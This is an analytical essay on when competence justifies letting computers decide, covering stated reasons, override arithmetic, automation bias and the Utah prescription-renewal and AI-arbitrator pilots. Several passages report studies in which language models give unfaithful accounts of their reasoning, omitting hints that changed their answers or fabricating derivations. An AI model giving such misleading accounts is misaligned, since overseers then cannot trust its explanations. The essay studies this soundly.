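Moor infers competence from good reasons, but when standards are fuzzy, an incompetent judge can give good reasons too. Suppose a professor grades by handwriting, giving neat essays an A and untidy ones a B, and writes his comments afterwards. He is clever and the essays are middling, so he can always find merits to justify an A or faults to justify a B. A colleague who checks his comments against any one essay will find them accurate. Only someone who compared many essays, or had one essay copied out in both neat and untidy handwriting, would discover that he was grading the handwriting.

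Stated reasons can support a particular decision, and they can also be evidence of competence. How well they support a decision depends only on their content, not on what caused the decision. If a judge rules for the tenant because she likes his face, but the statute she cites does settle the case in his favor, the tenant should win. To be evidence of competence, reasons must also reflect what led to the decision, because competence concerns the decisions that come next. The colleague who reads the professor's comments wants to learn how the professor will grade other essays, and he can learn this from the comments only if they reflect what determines the grades.

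Invented reasons are harder to pass off when standards are clear, because a false answer is hard to justify to someone who can check it. Fuzzy standards make several decisions defensible, so a capable writer can defend whichever one he chose, even if he chose it for some other reason. Moor therefore asks us to rely most on stated reasons in the cases where they are easiest to make up.

People make up reasons for their decisions without knowing it. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. Similarly, the federal judges in the war crimes experiment cited precedent and policy in their written reasons, although it was the defendant's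 character that had changed their decisions. A reader of any one opinion could not have known this.

Language models have the same fault. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. They examined the cases where adding the hint switched a model's answer to the one hinted at. The reasoning that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote before answering mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so readers who took length as a sign of care would have been misled.

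*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models with ordinary questions instead of artificial hints. The researchers asked a model in one conversation whether X was bigger than Y and in another whether Y was bigger than X. Sometimes the model answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time, which suggests that it had leaned towards "yes" and built the argument to fit. The small model GPT-4o-mini showed this pattern on 13% of question pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it reasoned at length, on 0.04%. The gap is encouraging, but these questions had right answers, so the lower rate may partly reflect fewer errors to justify. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also left most of the hints out of its stated reasoning.

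Both studies tested models from early 2025 or before, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. But a model's words may still be an unreliable guide to its behaviour, since a model may call an action harmful when asked about it and still take that action during a task.

Moor's claim is still useful, but evaluators should test stated reasons as well as read them. They can change something that ought to make no difference, such as the handwriting, the defendant's manner or the order of the question, and see whether the decision changes. They can know that two copies of an essay deserve the same grade without knowing what that grade is. These tests give a decision maker a kind of track record even when standards are fuzzy. They can reveal a bias, but a consistent grader may still have bad taste.

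### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, the reasons given for a conclusion can be enough to establish that it is correct, without considering the author's track record. A proof in a formal language such as Lean consists of small steps, each of which must follow from axioms or earlier results by fixed rules. A short program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if one fails. The check is the same whether a professor, a student or an AI system wrote the proof, and regardless of how often the author has been wrong before. AI systems now write proofs of open research problems in this form.

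In Goldman's terms, the checker gives novices something close to the direct justification that an expert's argument normally can't give them. They still rely on the checker's kernel, but the same kernel checks every proof, and it is small enough for specialists to examine thoroughly. It doesn't matter whether the proof reflects how the author found the result, or how persuasive the author is, because the kernel checks only whether each step follows the rules of the logic.

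Someone must still check that the formal statement means what people think it means. If a theorem assumes a number that is both even and odd, the kernel will accept a proof of anything about that number. Mathematicians do this check by reading the definitions and the statement, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

Legal reasoning is not proof, though it can resemble it, and some legal tasks, such as working out when a prison sentence ends, come closer than others. A computer could check that an opinion's conclusion follows from its premises. But when a court must decide whether a driver took reasonable care, the dispute is nearly all about a premise that no axiom supplies, and formalizing the rest of the argument would not resolve it.

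### Looking inside

Besides the record and the stated reasons, Moor mentions evidence from analysing how the computer works internally, perhaps by reading its program. He thinks this is useful but not essential. Good enough performance justifies inferring competence without looking inside, as we do with people all the time. But inspection helps when a computer can't give a justification the evaluator needs, and programmers depend on it during development.

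MYCIN's rules were easy to inspect, but they could still surprise the people who read them. When two researchers varied how finely the program graded its certainty factors, its recommendations hardly changed, even though the factors had looked like an important part of its reasoning. The team concluded that the content of the rules mattered more than the numbers attached to them.

A language model consists of billions of numbers that nobody wrote, rather than a list of rules, so researchers have to work out what the numbers do. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces some of the internal steps of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model ran two processes at once. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave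 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the one and add the tens. That method is valid, but the model had not used it. In another test, a user gave the model a hard calculation together with a suggested answer. The researchers could see the model working backwards from the suggestion to find steps that would lead there, but the steps it wrote looked like an ordinary derivation.

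These methods capture only part of what a model does, even on short questions, so nobody can yet inspect how a model decides a custody dispute the way a physician could inspect MYCIN's rules. Moor would say that nobody has to if the model performs well enough. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a case that tests this. In the 1990s, researchers trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the others home. A neural network was the most accurate. But another program produced rules that people could read, and one rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true of the data because hospitals had sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment saved many of them. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent such patients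 home. The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern, so they decided not to use it on patients.

This doesn't refute Moor's principle, because the network's record was for predicting deaths under the usual care, and nobody had tested it at deciding who should get that care. A record of those decisions would eventually have exposed the fault, but some of the patients would have died. The researchers found the problem first by reading the rules.

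## When competence justifies handing over a decision

Even if a hospital establishes that a program chooses treatments better than its doctors do, it must still decide whether the program should choose them. Moor regards this as a question about values. He works towards an answer through three rules, which he calls "dubious maxims" because each sounds sensible but would sometimes leave people worse off.

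### Decisions that people want to make

One rule is that computers should never make decisions that humans want to make. People enjoy running their own lives, and Moor imagines a computer that competently decides which shoe you should put on first in the morning. It would take away a small freedom without providing any benefit. As a counterexample to the rule, he says that people might want to keep making certain medical decisions, but if a computer's diagnoses and treatments would save many lives, there is "a powerful moral argument for letting computers decide".

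Moor's example doesn't say which people want to decide. If they are doctors, their wish to keep interesting work counts for little against a patient's life. A patient's wish to decide about their own body counts for much more, since an adult may refuse a life-saving transfusion however good the computer's record is. The example is most convincing for medical questions that patients never decided anyway, such as which bacterium is causing a fever. A computer could answer those instead of the doctor, and the patient could still refuse the treatment. So Moor refutes the rule as he words it, but not a narrower rule that protects decisions mainly affecting the person who wants to make them.

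The broad rule would also forbid nearly everything. In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) asked Americans how much AI involvement they would want in 100 tasks, including cleaning the house and breaking up with a partner. Overall, people did not prefer full automation for any task, and they most often wanted a person in charge with an AI helping. Their trust in the machine predicted their answers best, while their enjoyment of the task had no statistically significant link to their answers after correction for multiple comparisons. Each task drew only about ten answers, and the survey predates ChatGPT, so preferences may well have shifted. But if people keep decisions mostly because they doubt the machine, a good track record could change their minds, and the rule would then forbid much less.

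### Decisions that people make better

Moor disputes another rule, that computers should never make decisions that humans make more competently. People want the more competent decision maker in charge when a life is at stake. But he argues that some work, such as certain factory jobs or long space flights, is so boring, slow or dangerous that it would be better to give it to a computer, even if the decisions were somewhat worse.

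Boredom is a doubtful example, because bored people make mistakes. An inspector might spot 99 of every 100 faulty parts in the first hour of a shift and 80 in the sixth, while a computer spots 90 all day. The computer may be more competent over the whole shift, in which case using it doesn't break the rule. Danger is a clearer example. A bomb-disposal expert beside a bomb may judge it better than a robot can, but sending the robot risks nobody's life.

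It also matters who the worse decisions harm. If the army sends a robot and it makes a mistake, the army may lose the robot. If the factory makes brakes, the computer spares the inspectors tedium, but drivers suffer from the faults it misses. Moor's argument holds only if the loss of competence is small or falls on people who would accept it.

The more competent human may not be available, which is a better counterexample than either of his. Colby had this case in mind when he proposed computer therapy for patients who saw a therapist once a month. Similarly, a radio signal takes about three to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there steers around rocks by itself, although a good driver sitting in it would probably do better. The rule compares the computer with the best human for the job, but people need to know how the computer compares with the human they would actually get.

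### Decisions that people cannot override

The rule Moor finds most reasonable is that computers should never make decisions that humans cannot override. He challenges it with a thought experiment in which tens of thousands of people die and hundreds of thousands are injured when humans drive, and far fewer when computers do, but the accident rate soars when people override the computer. He concludes that there would then be a persuasive argument, both moral and prudential, for not letting people override it.

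The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because people may take over from the computer mostly when something is already going wrong. Suppose they take over in 100 emergencies and crash in 40. That accident rate is very high, but if the computer would have crashed in 60 of the same emergencies, taking over prevented 20 crashes. The argument therefore also needs the premise that overriding the computer caused the accidents. An engineer could test this by replaying each emergency in a simulator and letting the computer finish the drive.

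With that premise added, the argument is sound, and aviation has long applied something like it. Since the A320 entered service in 1988, the flight computers on Airbus airliners have normally blocked pilots' commands that would stall the aircraft or overstress it. Boeing's 737 MAX shows how the same idea can go wrong. In 2018 and 2019, software that relied on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the noses of two aircraft down as the pilots struggled to pull them up. Both crashed, killing 346 people. The pilots could have switched the software off, but before the first crash Boeing had not told them that it existed. Removing an override therefore requires evidence of what the machine does when its own equipment fails, as well as a good average record.

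Losing the power to reverse a single decision is different from losing the power to end the arrangement. A passenger in a driverless taxi can ask it to pull over but can't steer it. The authorities can take the whole fleet off the road, as California did with Cruise's in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian. Moor's thought experiment supports giving up only the power to reverse single decisions. He also says that people have a continuing responsibility to ask whether a computer is competent and whether using it serves their values, and there would be little point in asking if they couldn't stop letting it decide.

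### The instrumental view

In place of the three rules, Moor proposes that we regard computer decision making "instrumentally". For each kind of situation, we should find out whether letting a computer decide would better promote our values and accomplish our goals. The rules then carry some weight but aren't always decisive. To his two questions about competence he adds a third: given our basic goals and values, why is it better to use a computer here than a human?

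His wording puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the computer. If the computer were only as competent as a human, they couldn't answer "why is it better?" unless it was also cheaper, quicker or safer. He expected strong pressure not to ask this question, especially from economic incentives. But he thought we could be dehumanized either by giving computers decisions that humans should make or by keeping decisions that computers should make.

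This view doesn't help with weighing one value against another. Two people could agree on every fact about driverless cars and still disagree over how many injuries the pleasure of driving is worth. Moor leaves such questions to our priorities among basic values, but few people have priorities that precise. His view is most useful when nearly everyone wants the same thing, such as fewer wrong decisions, but people disagree about how to get it.

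### When overriding helps

Whether people should be able to override a computer is often a dispute of that kind, and simple arithmetic settles part of it. Take 1,000 yes-or-no cases in which a machine alone makes 30 errors. Reviewers in one office reverse 35 of its decisions, of which 10 were wrong and 25 were right. The 10 wrong decisions are now right and the 25 right ones are now wrong, so the total is 30 − 10 + 25 = 45 errors. Reviewers in another office reverse 20 wrong decisions and 5 right ones, which leaves 30 − 20 + 5 = 15. In general, if people reverse W wrong decisions and R right ones,

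errors = 30 − W + R

Overriding the computer's decisions reduces errors only when more than half of the decisions people reverse were wrong.

This is hard because the machine's right decisions outnumber its wrong ones by 970 to 30. The reviewers in the first office could somewhat tell good decisions from bad, reversing a third of the wrong ones and under 3% of the right ones, but they still made things worse. To break even, a reviewer must be about 32 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one (970 ÷ 30). As the machine improves, reviewers need finer judgment to improve on it. If it makes only three errors in 1,000 cases, the break-even ratio rises to about 332.

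The condition assumes that all errors are equally bad. If missing a cancer is ten times as harmful as ordering a needless biopsy, a radiologist who overrules a machine's "all clear" does more good than harm as long as more than one in eleven of those reversals finds a cancer. The condition also assumes that there are only two options. When there are more, a reviewer may replace one wrong answer with another.

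### The broken leg

Meehl, who showed how often simple formulas match trained clinicians, also described a case in which a person clearly should overrule a formula. The formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but a clinician knows that he has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare for anyone to have included them in the formula, so the clinician is right to ignore its prediction.

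The broken-leg case is persuasive because the broken leg is an undisputed fact with an obvious effect, and the formula doesn't include it. Most reasons for overruling a formula are weaker. An interviewer may think a feeling that a candidate "has something special" is the same kind of exception, but the formula may be better without it. Meehl himself worried that clinicians would see such exceptions too often.

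Employers seem to overrule hiring tests too often. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that tested applicants for low-skilled service jobs and let managers hire against the test's recommendations. If the managers had been using good private information, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with better workers, but their workers left sooner. Staying in a job is only one measure of a good hire, and some managers may have cared about others, but on that measure their exceptions did more harm than good.

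A sensible policy would let reviewers overrule the machine when they can name a fact it lacked, and would record each reversal and its outcome. After a few hundred reversals, the record would show whether the reviewers were helping. Reviewers could still invent facts to fit their hunches, but others could check those facts.

### People and machines together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them brought a gain when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding people usually made the results worse than the AI's own. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they tested systems much weaker than today's. Still, one would expect this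 pattern from the arithmetic of overriding, and stronger systems would make it more common.

Newer trials have found combinations of people and machines that do work, and in these people don't have to watch for the machine's mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a tool built on OpenAI's models in 15 Nairobi clinics. The clinicians made the decisions, while the tool read their notes in the background and interrupted only when it found a possible problem. Across 39,849 patient visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, according to physicians who reviewed the records. Patients' reports of their recovery showed no clear difference, so the benefit to health remains uncertain.

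*Screening Performance and Characteristics of Breast Cancer Detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence Trial* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women that divided the labour differently. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the trial's AI group, a program scored each image for risk, one radiologist read most of the images, and two read those with the highest scores. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in this group, against 5.0 with the usual method, with almost the same rate of false alarms and 44% less reading. The program determined how many radiologists read each image, but radiologists still decided whether to call a woman back.

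Both trials compared people and the machine together with people alone. Neither tested the machine alone, so they can't show whether it would have done better without the people. They do show that the choice isn't limited to a machine that decides everything and a human who can veto it.

### Supervisors who stop watching

The arithmetic holds only if reviewers actually check the machine's work. In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued that this is unrealistic for any machine that is usually right. They drew on decades of research into pilots and factory operators, including a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a screen where almost nothing happens. People also come to trust a reliable machine and stop checking it, whereas they stay alert when a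 machine often fails.

Zerilli and colleagues conclude that nobody should use such tools for high-stakes decisions, except in special circumstances, unless the tools are significantly better than humans. Suppose people alone would make 25 errors in 1,000 cases and the machine makes 30. A manager installs it to save time and counts on staff to catch its mistakes. If they stop checking, W and R both fall to zero and the total stays at 30, which is worse than before. Since staff may catch nothing, the machine has to be good enough without supervision.

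*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows how strongly a computer's suggestions can sway experts. In the study, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80% to 20%. Experience gave some protection, but a hospital that relied on even its most experienced readers to catch the system's errors would have missed about half of them.

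To avoid this problem, Zerilli and colleagues suggest that a manager wait for a machine that is good enough, or divide the task so that the machine alone handles the parts it does nearly perfectly and people do the rest. They also allow the use of an obviously imperfect tool, because people continue to question its output, but they urge great caution when the stakes are high.

Their threshold conflates two standards, being nearly perfect and being better than humans. If people get 200 of 1,000 cases wrong and a machine gets 100 wrong, the machine is much better than they are but far from perfect. Its supervisors may grow complacent and miss most of the 100 errors, but using it still halves the total. A machine must be nearly perfect for supervision not to matter. To justify using it, Moor would require only that the results be better than the alternative.

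The proposal also resembles the rule against giving computers decisions that people make better, and it has the same weakness, because a tool slightly worse than a doctor may still help a patient who can't get a doctor. But the proposal is right about promises of human oversight. A company that defends a mediocre system by saying that staff check every decision should have to show how many wrong decisions the staff reverse.

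### Skills that fade

Even a flawless machine could do harm if people lost the ability to do without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Four Polish clinics had introduced a system that points out possible growths during the examination. Before the clinics introduced it, the 19 experienced doctors in the study found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they used the system for only some patients, and they found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of those they examined without it.

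A fall of six percentage points in a few months would be alarming if the system had caused it, but the study can't show that, because patients were not assigned at random and the clinics also became much busier. Examinations with the system found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than doctors had achieved unaided before it arrived. Since such systems usually increase detection, the patients or the working conditions may also have changed. The study gives a good reason to run a proper trial, and some reason to have doctors keep practising without the system in the meantime.

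Loss of skill matters most where people are supposed to catch the machine's errors or take over when it breaks down. It lowers W, so an override that helped at first may become useless without anybody noticing. If the machine is always available and nobody needs to check it, patients lose nothing when doctors forget how to do the task themselves, just as people with calculators lose nothing by forgetting how to work out a square root by hand.

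Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman think that something is lost even then, at least when the decision takes practical judgment. They start from Aristotle's view that people acquire this judgment by using it, and that using it well is a large part of a good human life. People exercise it when they decide whom to hire or how severely to punish someone. If computers take over such decisions, people will lose the habit, and the loss may spread to their private lives. Eisikovits and Feldman grant that the computers' decisions may well be fairer than ours, but they object to the effect on the people who no longer decide.

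They illustrate it with Lois Forer, a Pennsylvania judge who gave less than the minimum sentence to a man who had lost his job, panicked about feeding his family, and robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun. Forer let him work by day and return to jail at night. When a higher court insisted on the minimum, she resigned because, as they see it, she had become a judge who was not allowed to judge. The example doesn't isolate their point, because the minimum sentence seems to have produced a worse result for the man, and they are worried about machines that produce better results. If a computer had suggested Forer's own sentence, the argument against using it would have depended on her need to exercise judgment, and a prisoner could fairly object that judges don't do their job for their own benefit.

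Eisikovits and Feldman anticipate this reply. They answer that people value both good results and the ability to judge, so society should at least discuss whether to trade one for the other. They also doubt that leisure would make up for the lost practice, since the loss is happening now and the leisure is hypothetical. But they offer no evidence that people who stop assessing loan applications become worse at raising children or choosing friends. Machines can also sharpen judgment when people keep making the decisions. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues analysed millions of moves by professional Go players and found that the quality of play rose markedly after programs surpassed the best humans. The players had studied the programs' games but still chose their own moves.

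In Moor's terms, lost skill is one of the consequences to count. It might justify reserving some cases for people, much as airlines have pilots practise flying by hand, but it would rarely outweigh saving many lives.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is delegating a medical decision in stages, so we can compare Moor's conditions with a real arrangement. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). State officials and Doctronic, a health technology company, signed it in October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. Technically, state and federal laws don't let AI programs handle prescriptions. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* that Utah waived the requirements and that the federal Food and Drug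 Administration signalled it didn't plan to intervene.

A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The system checks a prescription database for anything more recent, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and overdue tests. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or pass the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that 192 drugs are permitted, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it back to a doctor.

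The company is given more authority as the evidence accumulates. For the first 250 patients, a doctor must review each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards, so they can correct a mistake but can't always prevent it. After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. This is close to what Moor recommends, since the state tests the system at the task it will perform before letting its decisions take effect.

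The evidence Doctronic first offered was less relevant. Its proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations by telephone or video, in which its system's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The company's founders co-wrote the study. The study shows competence at treating new complaints, which the agreement doesn't let the system do and which is a different task from deciding whether somebody should stay on a blood thinner.

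The pilot's own results are more useful. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second looked at the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved. The 91% is the better guide because the second doctor saw only cases the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the approval rate but not lower it. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review.

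Doctors thought that 31% of the cases the system had passed to them for clinical reasons didn't need a doctor. The company says it can adjust the system to approve more cases, but that would reduce needless referrals at the risk of more wrong approvals, and a needless referral is usually less harmful.

The first phase has only 250 patients, so even if none had a harmful renewal, the rule of three would leave a rate as high as 1.2% plausible. The next phase matters more for safety, and accounts of it differ. The agreement requires doctors to review every decision for 1,000 patients, while Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10%. Finding no harmful renewals among all 1,000 patients would reduce the highest plausible rate for that group to 0.3%, compared with 3% if only 100 were checked.

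The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, records no serious safety incidents. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone might exploit to trick the system. The office says it doesn't yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it planned to measure most of them later.

That leaves Moor's value question only partly answered. The case for the system is that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas, that people who can't get a renewal stop taking their medicine, and that doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. If so, the system should be compared with a doctor's hurried renewal or a missed month of medicine. Its agreement with a careful reviewer doesn't show how it compares with either.

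A prescription renewal can also depend on an unusual fact that the system doesn't have. A patient who takes lisinopril for blood pressure may truthfully say that they had their blood test, without knowing that it showed a dangerous level of potassium. The result is in their clinic's records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considered whether the pilot should depend on access to such records, and compared the system's information with what doctors ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair, but if doctors often lack the test result too, that is a reason to give it to both the doctors and the system.

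The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the pilot. In its reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that a doctor reviews every renewal in the first phase. That is reassuring about the first phase, but the pilot hands over the decision only in later phases, which it had not reached after seven months.

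In October 2026 Utah approved three more pilots, which cover first prescriptions for acne, further renewals, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026) reports that all three could eventually run without human review. A first prescription requires a diagnosis, whereas a renewal relies on one already made, so even a perfect record of renewals would be little evidence that a system can treat acne.

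### An AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit that runs private alternatives to court, began offering an AI arbitrator in November 2025. It started with construction disputes that the parties agree to settle on documents alone, and both sides must agree to use the AI. The developers drew on more than 1,500 past construction awards. The system summarizes each side's claims and asks the parties to confirm that the summaries are accurate. It then assesses the merits and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, can change it, and issues the final award.

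Letting the parties correct the summary is a good safeguard because they know the dispute better than any outsider and can supply facts the system has missed. Requiring both sides to agree to AI arbitration also respects people's wish to choose who decides for them. Their agreement will mean less if large contractors start writing AI arbitration into standard contracts that small subcontractors can't realistically refuse.

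Formally, the system is able to decide the case, but only the human arbitrator has the power to. How much of that power the arbitrator keeps in practice depends on how carefully they read the system's draft. Reaching a different decision is harder with a well-organized draft in hand than when starting from scratch, and the Association promotes the service as faster and cheaper, which gives everyone a reason to review the draft quickly. A builder with a $20,000 claim may otherwise spend much of it on the dispute, so speed and low cost do answer Moor's question about why a computer might be better, although they don't show that the awards are as good.

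Construction disputes have less precise standards than prescription renewals, so later events won't reveal most wrong awards. Comparing the system's drafts with the past awards that informed it won't reliably reveal errors either, because the arbitrators who made those awards may have been wrong. The Association could have a second arbitrator decide a sample of cases without seeing the draft, then have experts rate both awards blind, as in the evaluation of MYCIN. It could also occasionally give an arbitrator a draft with a deliberate error, stop it before it reached the parties, and count how often the arbitrator noticed. American courts seldom overturn an arbitration award merely because of factual or legal errors, so the human reviewer will usually be the last person able to correct a mistake.

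## Objections that competence does not give a right to decide

Doctronic's program may renew prescriptions because Utah's government allows it, and the AI arbitrator may draft an award because both parties agreed to use it. A company that built a better system without such permission would lack standing, the moral or political right to decide other people's cases. Several philosophers argue that computers lack standing however well they perform, or that nobody has the right to give it to them.

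### Being right and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority*, the political philosopher David Estlund (2007) argues that being an expert does not give someone the right to be obeyed. He calls the mistaken inference the expert/boss fallacy, and replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" On this view, even if a program chose fairer sentences than any judge in the country, it would not follow that courts should obey it.

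A surgeon may be certain that you need an operation, but the right to operate comes mainly from your consent. Governments can't rely on consent, because most people have never agreed to the state they live under. Estlund therefore considers the principle that whoever knows best may make and enforce laws. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of an online debate, he points out that this principle would give Catholics a right to rule if Catholicism were true. People who reasonably doubted Catholic doctrine would have to obey laws based on it, which he finds implausible. The same objection applies if economists or a computer take the place of Catholics.

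Estlund thinks a claim to expertise supports authority only if it is acceptable from every qualified point of view. He disqualifies crazy and vicious views, such as the belief that one race should rule others, but not views that are merely mistaken. A sentencing program would struggle to pass this test. Someone who thinks prison should deter crime and someone who thinks it should reform criminals disagree about which sentences are good, so the program's record may impress one and alarm the other. Estlund also thinks sane people have a reason to distrust even impressive experts such as educated voters, who might share a bias that nobody has yet thought to check for. A program might have such a bias too.

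In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan replies that "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us". Estlund partly agrees. He notes that nobody would accept making laws by coin toss, even though it would give everyone an equal chance of affecting them, namely none. People expect a vote to do better than chance. His model is the jury, whose verdict binds people even if it is wrong, partly because trials have some tendency to reach the truth. A jailer who privately thinks a prisoner innocent must not open the cell, and a neighbour who thinks an acquitted man guilty must not punish him. So on Estlund's account, a computer's competence would count towards its authority but would not be enough to establish it.

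The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gives the best-known argument for basing authority on expertise. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argues that someone normally has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their instructions than by deciding for yourself. A patient with an infection already has reason to take the right drug at the right dose. If a program picks the dose better than the patient can, following it serves the patient's own purpose. The patient also has to follow it when it seems wrong, because someone who obeys only when they agree is still relying on their own judgment. This authority varies from person to person. Raz thought that an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety, and a dosing program would likewise have no authority over a specialist who doses better.

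Raz later added the condition that getting the decision right must matter more than making it oneself, which would exclude decisions such as choosing a spouse. *Authority and Expertise* describes a further limit in politics. In a society whose members disagree deeply, citizens may have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts, or may have reason to obey different ones. Raz's view therefore suits the dosing program much better than the sentencing program. The patient plainly has reason to recover, but it is less clear that a defendant has reason to spend a third year in prison, and citizens disagree about the purpose of that year.

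Estlund's question applies to human judges too. They hold office because someone with the authority to appoint them did so, not because they are the wisest lawyers available, and a legislature could in principle appoint a program. Estlund says in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that his question isn't rhetorical and sometimes has a satisfactory answer. His objection defeats the claim that a computer's record alone entitles it to power. But it doesn't rule out people who have authority passing it on to a machine, so a critic who wants to forbid that needs another argument.

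### Treating people as less than whole

Weizenbaum argued that using computers to judge or counsel people dehumanizes them. As Buchanan reconstructed the argument, we shouldn't give computers tasks that call for empathy, because they can never fully understand human problems and it is wrong to treat people as less than whole. The conclusion needs a further premise, that anyone who doesn't fully understand you is treating you as less than whole. That isn't true of people. A night nurse who knows only your chart can treat you with complete respect, while a con artist may understand you very well and see you only as a source of money. It also isn't always wrong to treat people as less than whole, as Buchanan's example of anonymous voting shows.

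Buchanan thought that programs are more dangerous in the hands of poor managers than in those of competent ones, who understand the basis for a program's decisions and are able and willing to override them. In his view, a program is less dangerous if it can show its line of reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions. He preferred the policy of the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wanted to give to man the things that are man's and to the computer the things that are the computer's. Weizenbaum could agree with that policy, since the dispute is about which things belong to each. Buchanan's better point is that Weizenbaum refused to give reasons. Weizenbaum had asked why anyone should have to explain the obligation to stop treating life as an object, and Buchanan answered that the public can't make informed decisions about research if scientists won't explain their own decisions.

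Weizenbaum offered McCarthy a comparison with surgeons. Many of them, he wrote, spend years seeing patients as objects to cut and sew, and end up seeing everybody that way, including themselves. He accepted that surgeons need some distance while operating, but he thought they should keep a sense of the patient as a whole person. He also thought nobody should lead patients to regard themselves as mere objects, and he feared that computer therapy would necessarily do so.

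Half of the comparison doesn't apply to a computer, which has no character for the work to coarsen. The other half is a prediction about patients. In a 2025 trial at Dartmouth College, people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders used a therapy chatbot and rated their working relationship with it about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a human therapist. That is some evidence against Weizenbaum's "necessarily", since people who felt like objects would probably have given lower ratings. But the trial lasted only weeks, and Weizenbaum worried about how a whole culture would come to see itself.

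### Dignity and the weight of a decision

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Christine Susienka (2026) gives an argument that doesn't depend on any such prediction and is meant to hold even if human experts would agree with every decision the machine made. It concerns high-stakes decisions by people who already have duties to the person affected, as a doctor has to a patient or a judge to a defendant. She thinks they must show that person what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which everyone deserves simply as a human moral agent.

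In her view, showing it requires somebody to bear the moral weight of the decision, which means endorsing it for this person while aware of what it will do to their life. A program can recommend life imprisonment, but it isn't vulnerable in the way the defendant is and can't have the sentence on its conscience. An official who merely reports the program's output doesn't bear that weight either.

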